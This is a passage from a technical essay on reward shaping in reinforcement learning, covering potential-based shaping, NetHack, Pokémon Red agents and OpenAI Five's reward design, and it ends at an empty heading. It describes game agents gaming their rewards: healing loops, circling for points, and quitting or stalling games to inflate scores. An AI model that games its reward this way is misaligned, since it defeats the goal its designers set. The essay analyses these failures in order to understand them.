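A potential can satisfy the theorem and still leave the agent with the credit assignment problem that shaping was supposed to ease. Suppose the trainer in the boat race uses the points collected so far as the potential, with γ = 1. Each lagoon target still gives a reward of 0.1 immediately. When the episode ends, the potential drops to 0 and the agent loses everything it has collected, so looping has no advantage. But an agent that loops for 1,000 steps receives a steady stream of rewards and then a single penalty of 30, and it has to learn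 that looping caused the penalty. If training ends before it does, the boat will still circle in the lagoon.

At the other extreme, the ideal potential is the value of each state under optimal play. In chess with γ = 1, the best move would then have an expected shaped reward of 0, and a blunder would bring an immediate penalty equal to the drop in the position's value, so the agent would not have to look ahead. A trainer who knew these values would not need to train an agent, but Klassen concludes that a good potential should approximate them.

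Ng and colleagues tested such approximations on grids where the agent had to walk from one corner to the opposite one and received a reward of −1 for each step. Each move went in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. They roughly estimated the number of steps left as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, and used minus that estimate as the potential. In another task the agent had to collect four flags in order before going to the goal, and the potential rose with each flag. If a direct route through all the flags takes about 40 steps, their formula gives −36 at the start and −28 after the first flag. Ng and colleagues report that such potentials can substantially reduce learning time. On a grid, however, knowing the distance to the goal nearly solves the task, and few long games have such a reliable measure of progress.

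Even the ideal potential can fail in practice. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) trained a Q-learner on a 25-by-25 grid with the true optimal values as the potential. When all Q-values started at 1 or at −1, the agent had not settled on a good policy after 100,000 steps. When they started at 0, it learned quickly, but its performance took much longer to stabilise.

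The reason lies in the first few updates. With this potential, the best action in each state has a shaped reward of 0 and all others have a negative one. If the Q-values start at 1, trying any action lowers its Q-value, so the agent has to try them all, perhaps several times. If they start at −1, trying almost any action raises its Q-value. With γ = 0.95, for example, an action with a shaped reward of −0.02 gets an estimate of −0.02 − 0.95 = −0.97. Since this is above −1, the agent repeats the action without ever having tried the better ones.

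Scaling up the potential does not solve this problem. If the reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for every other step, and the Q-values start at 0, the potential has to stay between 0 and 1. If it were above 1, the step into the goal would have a negative shaped reward, and the agent's first success would make it less likely to repeat that step.

Müller and Kudenko instead add a constant c to the potential of every state except the final ones. This keeps the ranking of the states and changes every policy's return by the same amount, −c. But it also changes the reward for each ordinary step by (γ − 1)c, so a suitable c can cancel a mismatch between the rewards and the starting values. On a grid where only the goal earned a reward, they tried several constants with each of three starting values. The agent reached the optimal policy within 250,000 steps only with the constant that matched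 the starting value, although the potential was a perfect guide in every case.

The correction can backfire when each step has a reward of −1. With γ = 0.95 and starting values of 0, cancelling that penalty requires a constant of −20. Since the final potential has to be 0, the last step of an episode then gives a reward of about 20, whether the agent has reached the goal or run out of time. In some runs the agent learned very quickly, but in others it got stuck returning to a place where an earlier episode had timed out. In theory such an agent would eventually find the goal often enough to correct itself, but these agents did not within the training they were given.

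The constant also mattered for agents with neural networks. In Cart Pole, an agent balances a pole on a moving cart and earns 1 per step, and Müller and Kudenko used a potential that was highest when the pole was upright. Agents whose constant lowered the reward for each step, or left it alone, learned faster than agents without shaping. Agents whose constant raised it performed close to zero throughout, far worse than those without shaping. In Mountain Car, a car has to build up momentum to climb a hill and loses 1 per step. Agents reliably solved this task with only two of the settings tried, and the better setting cancelled the step penalty. These are small tasks with ten runs per setting, so the same constants may not work in long games. But the results show that an agent can succeed with one potential and fail with another, even when both rank all states identically and leave the optimal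 policy unchanged.

In long games, shaping can also penalize progress when γ is below 1. Suppose γ = 0.998 and the boat race takes 2,000 steps, so each step forward raises the potential by 0.0005. Halfway round, the shaping reward for a step forward is 0.998 × 0.5005 − 0.5, or about −0.0005. Standing still would give −0.001, so moving forward is still better, but a learner with starting values of 0 receives a penalty the first time it tries the right action. The reward for moving forward is negative on every step after the first quarter of the course.

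Müller and Kudenko show that every continuous potential has this problem for small enough changes. They reduce it by making the potential grow exponentially, so that the smallest gain that earns a positive reward is the same everywhere. With their base of 32, this threshold would be about 0.0006 in the long boat race, still slightly more than the boat covers in a step. A base of 100 would lower it to about 0.0004, which is less than the boat covers in a step.

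A trainer without a good measure of progress can try to learn a potential from data, such as human demonstrations. If the agent keeps learning the potential while it plays, a state's potential changes over time, which the original proofs did not cover. *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012) extended the theory to this case. The sum still telescopes as long as the number subtracted on leaving a state is the one that was added on entering it, so the optimal policy stays the same, but the equivalence with starting values no longer holds. Müller and Kudenko also see a practical problem, because Q-values that suited the old potential may be too high or too low for the new one. They leave open how to change a potential during training without losing its benefit.

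## NetHack and Pokémon Red, where the result is too far away to learn from

Potential-based shaping needs a good measure of progress, which long single-player games often lack. NetHack and Pokémon Red take people many hours to finish, and it is hard to tell how much any one action contributes. They also lack the equally weak opponent that gives an agent early wins in self-play. Researchers have therefore rewarded agents for raising the game's score, reaching new places or triggering events on a hand-written list.

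### NetHack and its score

NetHack is a dungeon game from 1987 that draws its world in text characters. To win, the player must descend through more than 50 levels to fetch the Amulet of Yendor, escape with it, and cross five final levels to offer it to a god. Players call this *ascension*. The game generates new levels each time, and a player whose character dies has to start again from the beginning. Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues (2020) report that experts usually need tens of thousands of turns to win, and that other successful players can need hundreds of thousands. Their paper, *The NetHack Learning Environment*, introduced software for training agents on the game.

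Küttler and colleagues thought learning agents would not achieve ascension in the foreseeable future, so they recommended comparing agents by the in-game score. In their score task, each step's reward is the increase in that score. Early in the game, most points come from killing monsters and reaching deeper levels. They warned that the score is an imperfect measure because experts can win while deliberately keeping it low.

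They also defined a scouting task, which gives a reward of 1 for each map square the agent uncovers. They trained separate agents on each task for a billion steps, with four characters and five runs each. The table shows the average score and average dungeon level reached.

| Character | Score, trained on score | Level, trained on score | Score, trained on scouting | Level, trained on scouting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
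| Monk | 748 | 5.4 | 372 | 5.3 |
| Valkyrie | 573 | 4.8 | 331 | 5.1 |
| Wizard | 314 | 3.5 | 222 | 3.8 |
| Tourist | 11 | 1.1 | 105 | 2.7 |

Monks trained on the score earned twice as many points as scouting monks but got no deeper. Küttler and colleagues suggest that scouting agents avoid fights, which loses them points but also keeps their experience level low, so they face weaker monsters. The tourist, a weak fighter, earned fewer points and reached shallower levels when trained on the score than when trained to scout. This is probably because scouting tourists find new squares every few steps, while a tourist seldom survives long enough to learn that killing monsters earns points.

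### One staircase away, or several

Some of the tasks give a positive reward only on success. In the staircase task, the agent receives 100 for reaching the stairs to the next level within 1,000 steps. Agents succeeded in 50% to 80% of episodes, depending on the character. They learned to kick in locked doors, although kicking a wall by mistake reduces the character's health. Because the game generates levels at random, the stairs are sometimes close to the starting point. These easy levels provide early successes, much as a weak opponent does in self-play.

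In the Oracle task, the agent receives 1,000 for finding the Oracle, a character who lives somewhere between levels five and nine. Only one episode, played by a valkyrie, succeeded. The agents reached level 1.1 on average, although monks with the same network and number of training steps reached level 5.4 when trained on the score. A monk could therefore get deep enough, but in the Oracle task it earned nothing for going down the first staircase. The only other reward was a penalty of 0.001 for any action that didn't advance the game's clock, which could teach an agent to stay out of menus and stop walking into walls, but not to look for stairs.

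### Hand-written programs against learned ones

*Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) reports on a competition open to both learned agents and hand-written programs. The organisers ranked entries by number of ascensions, then median score, then mean score. They varied the character's role from game to game and, in the final phase, ran each submission on 4,096 games. The competition lasted 144 days and drew 631 submissions.

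No entry came close to ascending, so the ranking depended on the median score. Hand-written programs took the top three places. The winner's median was 5,300, nearly three times that of the best entry in the neural category. That entry used a trained network for fighting and hand-written rules for everything else. It scored nearly five times as much as the 2020 baseline. Human players who ascend score 6.98 million on average, more than 1,300 times the winner's median.

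The best hand-written program, AutoAscend, switches between strategies that can interrupt one another. It stops exploring when a monster appears, and it stops fighting when it needs emergency healing. To avoid starving, it eats fresh corpses until it is full, turns to its rations when it gets hungry, and prays as a last resort. Its programmers already knew that food matters, but a learning agent has to discover that eating now can prevent starvation much later. The Kakao Brain team trained its network from scratch, with separate agents and shaping rewards for five roles and 10 billion steps of training per agent.

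Many teams found ways to raise the median score without getting closer to winning. Some kept their characters on the first dungeon level, where the monsters are less dangerous. Hambro and colleagues think this contributed to the many deaths from starvation, since a character who doesn't explore runs out of food quickly. Other programs ended a game once it reached a certain score, to save time. The best neural entry quit 46% of its games. This makes sense under a median, because extra points in a game already well above it don't affect the ranking.

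This resembles reward farming, but people designed some of these programs by hand, so reinforcement learning can't be the whole cause. The teams were optimising a measure that rewarded survival near the entrance. Hambro and colleagues suggested that future contests count achievements instead, as the NetHack tournament Junethack does. If each achievement counts only once, a program gains nothing by staying where it has already earned all the achievements available.

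Researchers still kept using the score. *diff History for Neural Language Agents* (2023) uses it to evaluate language-model agents and calls it a measure of meaningful progress. Others turned to imitation, which needs no reward. *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (2023) extended the NetHack software to record a program's current strategy along with each keystroke. An existing dataset already contained games played by AutoAscend, a hand-written program, so learned programs can now be trained to imitate it. *BALROG* (2024), a test of language models on games, notes that agents trained from scratch particularly struggle with NetHack, and attributes this to the sparse reward, credit assignment, and the game's length and randomness. These results are not a good guide to how current language models would do.

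### Four rewards for Pokémon Red

Pokémon Red is a 1996 role-playing game for the Game Boy in which the player catches and trains creatures, defeats eight gym leaders and then beats the Champion. In *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning*, Pleines, Addis and colleagues (2025) trained agents with PPO on roughly the first fifth of the game. The agent sees a shrunken screen, a map of nearby places it has already visited, the health and levels of its creatures and a list of completed events. At each step it presses one of seven buttons. An episode lasts 10,240 steps, plus 2,048 for every event the agent completes.

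The reward has four parts:

- 2 for each event, such as beating a trainer or advancing the story
- 0.005 for each place the agent visits for the first time in the episode
- 2.5 times the fraction of health restored, added up over the agent's creatures
- 0.5 for each level its creatures have in total, up to 22, and 0.125 for each level above that

The lower rate above 22 is meant to discourage the agent from fighting wild creatures endlessly to gain levels. The healing reward has no such limit. Restoring one creature from 20% of its health to full earns a reward of 2, as much as a story event or 400 new places, and the agent can earn it again whenever the creature has been hurt. It has the same fault as Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle reward, because the agent gains reward when a creature's health rises but loses none when it falls.

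### What each reward contributed

Pleines and colleagues ran each experiment five times and tested the agent from each run at 25 points during training, for 30 episodes each time. Their standard agent starts with Squirtle, a water creature that is strong against Brock, the first gym leader. Later milestones are reaching Cerulean City, beating its gym leader Misty and completing a short quest for a character named Bill. The table gives the share of episodes that reached each milestone, at the best point in training.

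| Reward | Beat Brock | Reached Cerulean City | Beat Misty | Completed Bill's quest | Places visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four parts | 99% | 85% | 27% | 11% | 4,275 |
| No level reward | 95% | 79% | 31% | 32% | 4,560 |
| No healing reward | 99% | 91% | 7% | 0% | 5,637 |
| Exploration reward × 10 | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3,284 |
| No exploration reward | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 35 |

The exploration reward mattered most. Without it, the agent visited about 35 places and reached no milestones, even though it could still earn the other three rewards.

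Multiplying the exploration reward by ten was almost as harmful. That agent avoided battles and menus to save steps for walking, so it rarely got past Brock, and it earned fewer extensions of the time limit. As a result, it visited fewer places than the standard agent, whose policy would have earned more exploration reward without discounting. The larger reward therefore favoured the wrong goal and made the agent worse at exploring. The discount factor of 0.997 probably contributed, because it gives very little weight to places that open up thousands of steps later.

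The effects of the other two parts are less certain. Removing the level reward seems to have helped with Bill's quest, but the results varied too much across the five runs to be sure. The agent's strongest creature still reached about level 27, as it did with the level reward, probably because most events are battles that also raise levels. Without the healing reward, the agent almost never visited a Pokémon Center, so when all its creatures fainted, it had to restart from its home town instead of a nearby Center. It still reached Cerulean City in 91% of episodes, but took about 28,800 steps instead of 25,300. Skilled human players took about 11,200 steps and completed every milestone.

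Pleines and colleagues also gave one agent a memory of earlier steps. It completed Bill's quest in 48% of episodes, compared with 11% for the standard agent under the same reward. The quest requires three actions in order without leaving the house, so memory may help more there than a different reward would. But the agent with memory beat Brock less often, and its runs took 24 days on average, compared with about 36 hours for a normal run.

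### Exploits and repairs

The healing reward led to the clearest case of farming. An agent that started with Bulbasaur learned to fight Zubat, a wild bat, in the Mt. Moon cave. Bulbasaur's Leech Seed and Zubat's Leech Life each restored their user's health, so the battle could go on almost forever. Before Bulbasaur fainted, the agent went to a Pokémon Center and earned another healing reward. It healed 399 times per episode on average, compared with 13 for the standard agent, and never reached Cerulean City. When Pleines and colleagues removed the healing reward, the agent reached the city in 26% of episodes.

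Some agents found a safer way to collect the healing reward by fighting wild creatures near the starting town and then having the player's mother heal them. They did this in at least one of five runs in several experiments, including the one that started with the fire creature Charmander. Removing the healing reward raised the Charmander agent's success rate against Brock from 69% to 94% and its rate of reaching Cerulean City from 53% to 88%. Without the reward, the agent also took longer to beat Brock, about 11,700 steps instead of 7,000. Pleines and colleagues did not test a healing reward that could be earned only a limited number of times, or one that penalized lost health.

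Another fault came from discounting rather than from any one reward. When the agent could choose its first creature, it consistently took Charmander, which was one step closer than Squirtle, although Squirtle is the best choice against Brock. With a discount factor of 0.997, getting the event reward of 2 one step later lowers its value by 0.006. The same reward for beating Brock 3,000 steps later is worth only 0.00024 at the moment of choice, so saving one step counts for about 25 times as much as beating Brock. With a factor of 0.9995, the reward for Brock would be worth about 0.45, and the one-step delay would lower the event reward's value by 0.001. Pleines and colleagues included 0.9995 in their tuning but settled on 0.997. In most of their experiments they chose the first creature themselves, which sidesteps the problem.

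Agents also often skipped the gym leader Misty. Her badge earns a reward of 2, the same as an optional errand, her Pokémon are hard to beat, and the player can reach the next city without beating her. Pleines and colleagues suggest that essential events may need a larger reward, but they didn't test this. None of their agents removed the tree that blocks the third gym. To remove it, the player has to find an item, use it to teach a suitable Pokémon the move Cut, and then use the move through a menu. No earlier part of the game requires any of these steps.

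The work grew out of an earlier project by Peter Whidden, which he described in the video *Training AI to Play Pokemon with Reinforcement Learning* (2023). One chapter, "PC Trauma", covers trouble with the computer where players store their creatures. A reward based on the total levels of the creatures being carried can easily cause such trouble. Storing a level-20 creature lowers the total by 20, and if the agent is penalized for the drop, it may learn to avoid the computer, which is in the same building where it could heal. A trainer can prevent this by rewarding only new highs in the total. The agent then isn't penalized for storing a creature, and it isn't rewarded again for the same levels when it takes the creature back out.

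Hand-built rewards still need such repairs. *PokeRL* (Mudireddy and Patibandla, 2026) describes agents that repeat button sequences, keep opening menus or wander aimlessly. It adds several mechanisms against loops and button spamming, along with frequent rewards for small steps. The goals were modest: leaving the player's house, reaching the tall grass outside the first town and winning the first battle against a rival.

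### Finishing Pokémon Red

A group that included Whidden and David Rubinstein, another of Pleines's co-authors, announced in March 2025 that its agent had completed the game, but its write-up, *Results and Concluding Thoughts*, says the agent wins "with a few caveats". According to *The Environment*, also part of the write-up, scripts gave the player unlimited money, threw away surplus items, taught Pokémon some essential moves and solved the boulder puzzles. The agent had won with each script removed on its own, but the group had not yet shown a stable win with all of them removed. *RL Algorithm and Policy* describes a small policy, with about 5 million parameters and a memory of around 1,000 steps.

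The group had to add rewards for places that matter to the story. Without them, the agent didn't spend enough time in the Rocket Hideout, a required area beneath a casino. It wandered the world "reward hacking" instead, as a member of the group explained in the discussion *Beating Pokemon Red with RL and <10M Parameters* (2025). With wild battles on, it ended up in a tower fighting the ghost Gastly. The extra rewards fixed this, but they gave the agent knowledge that a human player gets from the dialogue. *Results and Concluding Thoughts* calls them the group's least favourite addition and says the group sees no way to remove them as long as the agent can't read.

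The exploration reward caused a different problem, because it runs out once the agent has visited everything within reach. The group cleared the record of visited places at intervals, without restarting the game, so that old places earned reward again. This keeps reward available throughout a game that takes a new human player about 25 hours. But it also lets the agent earn reward by repeating a route, although only once between resets.

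The group also used a technique it called swarming, which changed where in the game the agents played rather than what they were rewarded for. Whenever one agent completed a required objective, all the others loaded its saved game and continued from there. The group did this to keep the training data consistent, but it also meant that only one agent had to find a way past each obstacle.

Language models have since finished Pokémon games without this kind of training. Google's Gemini beat Pokémon Blue in 2025, and Anthropic's Claude beat Pokémon Red in 2026 after more than a year of attempts with successive models, as the forum post *on getting unstuck* recounts. Both used extra software, such as a tool for saving screenshots to look at later. These models can read the dialogue and were probably trained on a lot of text about Pokémon, so their success doesn't show that an agent could learn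 the game from a reward for finishing it.

### Paying for novelty

The exploration rewards in both games are *novelty bonuses*, intermediate rewards for reaching states that are new to the agent. In Pokémon Red, the agent receives a fixed amount for each new place. NetHack rarely shows the same situation twice, so an exact list of visited states would help little. Küttler and colleagues tried Random Network Distillation, which estimates how unfamiliar a state is by training one network to predict the output of another network whose weights are random and fixed. The predictions improve for the kinds of states the agent sees often, so a large error suggests that a state is unfamiliar. The agent receives this error as a bonus.

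Adding the bonus to the ordinary reward raised success in the staircase task from 77% to 91% for monks and from 75% to 91% for valkyries, but lowered it from 80% to 67% for wizards. The bonus also made agents worse at a task that rewarded eating, and it didn't enable them to find the Oracle.

Novelty can also be worthless. In the standard example, a television in a maze shows random static. Every picture is new and no network can predict the next one, so an agent with a novelty bonus may stop to watch and never leave. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell describe novelty bonuses as reward shaping in a larger problem, whose state includes what the agent knows as well as where it is. A new state is worth visiting if it improves the agent's position or teaches it something useful, and static does neither. They give broad conditions under which such bonuses do limited harm.

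Pokémon Red has its own version of the noisy-TV problem. The water on its maps is animated, so a bonus for new screen images could reward an agent for standing still and watching it. 80 Level's *AI Learns to Play Pokemon Red* reports that Whidden's early agent got distracted after leaving the starting area. Pleines and colleagues reward new map coordinates instead, which don't change when the water moves. The agent also can't keep collecting the bonus by walking in circles, because each coordinate counts only once per episode. But the agent keeps the bonus when the episode ends, so the bonus is not potential-based and can still change the best policy.

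NetHack produces new situations almost everywhere, whether or not the player is getting closer to winning. Küttler and colleagues trained agents on the novelty bonus alone, and the agents made no significant progress through the dungeon, even when the dungeon was the same in every episode. They expect that bonuses for novelty or surprise generally won't be enough for this game.

### An agent rewarded only for finishing

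None of these projects reports training an agent rewarded only for completing NetHack or Pokémon Red. With the same computing power, such an agent would almost certainly have learned nothing about how to win, because it would never have completed the game.

A rough calculation for Pokémon Red supports this. Pleines and colleagues ran 32 games in parallel for about 36 hours, which allows at most about 1.6 billion steps at the emulator speed they measured. In the 2025 discussion of the finished agent, someone who appears to belong to the group wrote that random inputs had failed to leave the first town after billions of steps. Another participant thought that random play could get halfway along the next road. Even if the second estimate is right, almost the whole game would remain. The agent without an exploration reward visited only 35 places, even though it could still earn rewards for events,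 healing and levels, which gave it much more to learn from than a completion-only agent would have.

The closest NetHack test of a win-only reward is the Oracle task, where agents failed to learn to reach a goal between levels five and nine. Winning the game requires descending through more than 50 levels and then getting back out with the amulet.

Agents might learn from a reward for winning alone if they started close to the end of the game. In the staircase task, agents can learn from a reward for success alone when the goal is sometimes nearby. A trainer could start Pokémon agents from a saved game just before the final battle, reward them only for winning, and move the starting point back as they improved. Swarming already uses saved games to move agents forward, but the group combined it with many intermediate rewards.

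Even then, an agent might win without learning to play well. Pokémon Red's random events depend on which buttons the player presses, so an agent that always starts from the same saved game could memorise a sequence of presses that brings lucky results. In NetHack, a program called SWAGGINZZZ manipulated the random number generator, a method that doesn't work in newer versions. Küttler and colleagues forbid such manipulation when testing agents, because an agent that ascended this way would earn the same reward as one that ascended through skilled play.

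## Dota 2, with hand-weighted rewards and one win-only experiment

In Dota 2, unlike in NetHack or Pokémon Red, self-play gives even an untrained agent some wins to learn from. OpenAI still gave its main Dota 2 agents many intermediate rewards. It also trained an agent for the one-on-one game on wins and losses alone, and later did the same on a small scale for the full game.

### The task and the reward table

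*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, the system for the full game. In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes each defend a base, and a team wins by destroying the other's main building, the Ancient. Computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march towards each base along three lanes. Heroes earn gold and experience by killing creeps and enemy heroes, and spend the gold on items that make them stronger. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and the system chooses an action on every fourth frame, so it makes about 20,000 decisions per game.

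Five copies of one neural network controlled the five heroes. Hand-written scripts bought the items, chose which abilities to improve and steered the courier that delivers purchases. The system could play 17 of the game's 117 heroes. OpenAI trained it with PPO over ten months, and in April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, two games to none.

The goal was to maximise the chance of beating professional players. OpenAI's team wrote the reward at the start of the project, drawing on its members' knowledge of the game, and changed it little afterwards. These are the main entries:

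| Event | Reward | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | every hero on the team |
| Own hero dies | −1 | that hero |
| Own courier dies | −2 | every hero on the team |
| Gold gained, per unit | 0.006 | that hero |
| Experience gained, per unit | 0.002 | that hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | that hero |
| Landing the killing blow on a creep (a "last hit") | −0.16 | that hero |
| Health rising from zero to full | 2 | that hero |
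| Destroying a tower, depending on its position | 2.25 to 4.5 | every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | every hero on the team |
| Taking the enemy Ancient from full health to zero | 5 | every hero on the team |

### What a kill is worth

The penalty for killing an enemy offsets only part of the reward for the gold and experience that the kill brings. For example, if a kill yielded 300 gold and 300 experience (invented figures), the agent would receive 1.8 for the gold and 0.6 for the experience. Subtracting the penalty of 0.6 would leave a net reward of 1.8. Even with no experience, the net reward would be positive if the kill yielded more than 100 gold. The penalty for last hits works the same way, and according to Berner and colleagues it lowers the total for a last hit to about 0.4.

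A hero's death carries a penalty of 1, in addition to the reward lost as its health ran down. Going from full health to zero reduces the reward by 2. By OpenAI's formula, losing the first half of the health bar accounts for 0.56 of that and losing the second half for 1.44, so the agent has more reason to protect a hero that is already hurt. The agent presumably gets the 2 back when the hero returns to life, which leaves a lasting penalty of 1 for dying. Because the health reward falls with damage as well as rising with healing, an agent can't build up reward by repeatedly getting hurt and healing, as agents did in Pokémon Red.

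In these raw numbers, a kill adds 1.8 to one team's reward and takes 1 from the other's, so each kill raises their combined reward by 0.8.

### Subtracting the other team's reward

This surplus is dangerous in self-play because the same policy controls both teams. If the teams take turns killing each other's heroes, both gain reward, and training strengthens the habit even if neither gets closer to winning.

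OpenAI prevents this by subtracting the enemy heroes' average reward from each hero's reward. In the example, the killer's 1.8 averages 0.36 per hero across its team, so each hero on the victim's team loses 0.36. The victim's −1 averages −0.2 per hero, so each hero on the killer's team gains 0.2. The killer's team now totals 2.8 and the victim's team −2.8, and an even exchange of kills earns neither team anything. When the winners receive their reward of 5, the subtraction also gives the losers a penalty of 5.

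However, a strong team can still gain reward by repeatedly killing a weak one instead of ending the game, because the subtraction removes only what both teams can gain together.

### Individual and shared reward

Most of the rewards for kills and gold go to one hero, although the others may have made them possible. A hero that cared only about its own reward would have reason to compete with its teammates for gold and little reason to die for them. OpenAI therefore mixes each hero's reward with the team's average, using a weight τ that it calls *team spirit*:

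hero's final reward = (1 − τ) × own reward + τ × team average

The table continues the example of one kill, after subtracting the enemy average.

| Hero | τ = 0 | τ = 0.3 | τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killer | 2.00 | 1.57 | 0.56 |
| Each of the killer's teammates | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Victim | −1.36 | −1.12 | −0.56 |
| Each of the victim's teammates | −0.36 | −0.42 | −0.56 |

With τ = 1, a team's five heroes have no reason to compete with each other, but each one's reward depends heavily on what the other four do. This makes it harder for a hero early in training to learn which of its actions helped. OpenAI therefore started τ at 0.3 and raised it to 1 during training.

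Short test runs support starting τ low. Berner and colleagues measured strength with TrueSkill, a rating computed from game results, in which random play scores 0 and a lead of 8.3 points means winning about 80% of games. Agents with τ = 0 were the fastest to reach the lowest ratings, but agents with τ = 0.5 were ahead by the time ratings reached 150 to 175. The evidence for ending with τ at 1 is weaker. Berner and colleagues expected this value to be best late in training but did not test it, and a second agent, Rerun, beat the final OpenAI Five in over 98% of games although its τ never went above 0.8.

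Individual rewards may also have caused trouble with the Divine Rapier, an item that drops when its owner dies and that anyone can then pick up. Rerun's agents, unlike the original ones, got worse once they began to use it. Berner and colleagues suspect that the item made rewards more erratic, and that the original agents avoided this because their τ had already reached 1 when they got access to it.

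### Scaling rewards with game time

Heroes become much stronger during a game, so the last part contains far more kills and gold than the first. Without a correction, learning would concentrate on the late game and neglect the opening. OpenAI multiplies every reward except the one for winning or losing by 0.6 for each ten minutes played. An event at minute 10 counts for 60% of its listed value, one at minute 30 for 22% and one at minute 45 for 10%. A barracks has a higher listed value than a win, but this reduction makes it worth less in practice, with a reward of 1.3 at minute 30.

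The scaling also discourages farming, though Berner and colleagues don't mention this. Suppose a team at minute 30 can either destroy the Ancient at once or kill one more enemy hero and win a minute later. With τ = 1 and OpenAI's final discount factor, the later win is worth 4.66 instead of 5. The scaled kill adds only 0.12, so the team does better to win immediately. Without scaling, the kill would add 0.56, and the team would do better to delay. The same calculation would apply a minute later, so the team could keep putting off the win, much as the CoastRunners boat kept circling in the lagoon instead of finishing the race.

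### A longer horizon

Discounting can make an agent short-sighted, as in the invented example where the agent took 1 point and gave up a later win. OpenAI describes its discount factor by a *horizon*, the time after which a reward counts for about 37% of its size. It lengthened the horizon from 60 seconds early in training to 840 seconds at the end. With a horizon of 180 seconds, a win 20 minutes away is worth 0.006 now, about a hundredth of an early kill at τ = 1. With a horizon of 840 seconds, the same win is worth 1.2, about twice as much as the kill.

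To test the effect of the horizon, Berner and colleagues took an agent trained with a horizon of 3 minutes and continued its training with different horizons. Longer horizons raised its win rate against the starting version, up to the longest they tried (6 to 12 minutes), although the gains shrank. It is unclear how much the last increase mattered, because Rerun surpassed OpenAI Five with a horizon of only 6 minutes.

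### What the missing guarantee means

Berner and colleagues modelled their reward loosely on potential-based shaping, but they note that its guarantee of leaving the best policy unchanged doesn't apply. One reason is that heroes in OpenAI's scheme keep the reward for gold even after they spend or lose it, so a hero that loses gold and earns it again gets the reward twice. With a potential based on the gold a hero holds, the hero would lose reward whenever it lost gold, and the team would give back the remaining reward when the game ended.

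So the policy that collects the most reward may not be the one that wins most often. The corrections make this less likely but can't rule it out. For instance, subtracting the enemy team's average reward removes the net reward for mutual killing but not for hoarding gold while the other team attacks.

OpenAI found a small gap of this kind by accident. While repairing a failed change to the network, a team member discovered that setting 128 of its learned numbers to zero made the agent win about 55% of games against the unaltered version. Berner and colleagues believe that training had missed this improvement because the shaped reward stayed about the same. They could not explain why zero was a special value. This is a single anecdote, but it shows that the agent could get better at winning without earning noticeably more reward.

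Large errors in the reward didn't always ruin the agent. OpenAI reported in 2018 that the version that beat amateur teams had trained with a bug that heavily penalized reaching level 25.

### Rewarding only the win

Before working on the full game, OpenAI built a bot for a version with one hero on each side. When the bot appeared in 2017, outsiders didn't know how OpenAI had rewarded it. Irpan (2017), in *Emergency Post Because OpenAI Just Revealed Their Dota 2 1v1 Bot*, expected a shaped reward and thought that a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss was barely possible. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) confirmed that the bot's reward was shaped, with rewards for health and last hits as well as for winning.

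OpenAI's 2018 post lists as one of its surprises that a one-against-one agent also learned to play well when its reward depended only on whether it won or lost. This agent took about ten times as long to train as agents with shaped rewards, and its progress partly stalled midway, whereas theirs was usually smooth. It reached a TrueSkill rating of 70, which OpenAI equates with semi-professional players, while the best shaped agent reached 90. If these ratings used the same scale as the later ones for the full game, the shaped agent would have beaten the win-only agent in about 97% of games.

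OpenAI reported these numbers in a few lines of a blog post, apparently from one run, with no learning curve. The win-only agent trained on 4,500 processor cores and 16 graphics cards, but the post doesn't give the computing power behind the best shaped bot, and we can't assume it was equal. That bot also had months of improvements behind it and a separately trained routine for the opening seconds. The 20-point gap therefore reflects much more than the difference in reward. The experiment does show that an agent can become good at this game without any reward for kills, gold or health, but not whether more training would have closed the gap.

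The opening routine was *creep blocking*, in which a hero walks in front of its own creeps to slow them down. OpenAI had used a special reward to teach this to the one-against-one bot. Later, a team member left agents training for a two-against-two game while he was on holiday, and the agents learned creep blocking without the special reward. More training had made that reward unnecessary, although OpenAI doesn't say that it had removed the other intermediate rewards.

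Berner and colleagues later reported a small win-only run on the full game. It reached a TrueSkill of 155, well above the 100 or so of OpenAI's scripted program, but it needed far more experience than a shaped agent to reach that level. Shaped agents in OpenAI's other small-scale tests passed 175, and the version that beat OG had 254. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the small win-only and shaped runs, because four identical shaped runs differed by only about 2 points.

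This comparison is cleaner than the first because the agents' settings differed only in the reward and the horizon. OpenAI had to lengthen the horizon because, at 180 seconds, a win 45 minutes away would count for less than a millionth of its full value. With the one-hour horizon given to the win-only agent, such a win counts for 47%. After watching the win-only agent's games, Berner and colleagues judged that it played the opening less well but had learned to coordinate fights near the end. One would expect this from the credit assignment problem, since thousands of later decisions obscure the effect of a good opening. A later win-only agent for the real-time game Generals.io allows a closer comparison.

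### When win-only training fails

An agent trained by self-play may still fail to learn from wins alone. *FightLadder* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test platform built from fighting games such as Street Fighter II, where two characters try to knock each other out. The simplest reward was 1 for winning a round and −1 for losing. Li and colleagues found that standard algorithms couldn't learn to play well from this reward, so they used a shaped one combining damage dealt, damage received and a bonus or penalty for the result.

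A FightLadder round is far shorter than a Dota 2 game, so length alone can't explain why win-only learning failed in FightLadder and worked in Dota 2. OpenAI had much more computing power and gave its agents prepared data on positions and health, while the FightLadder agents had to learn from the picture on the screen. Li and colleagues also simplified the task by letting agents perform complicated special moves with a single action, but the win-only reward still didn't work.

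Li and colleagues chose the shaped reward so that the policy that wins more often should also have the higher expected reward. This holds only if the bonus for winning is large enough. Suppose one fighter wins 60% of rounds, each by 5% of a health bar, and loses the other 40% without landing a blow. On average it receives 0.37 of a bar more damage per round than it deals. If dealing and receiving damage have equal weight, the bonus for winning and the penalty for losing must each be worth almost two full bars to make up for this. With closer win rates, they would have to be larger still. Users can also make the agent more aggressive by changing the weights. If damage dealt counts for more than damage received, two fighters who trade blows can both gain reward. OpenAI solved this problem by subtracting the other team's reward.

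### Weights that suit one algorithm

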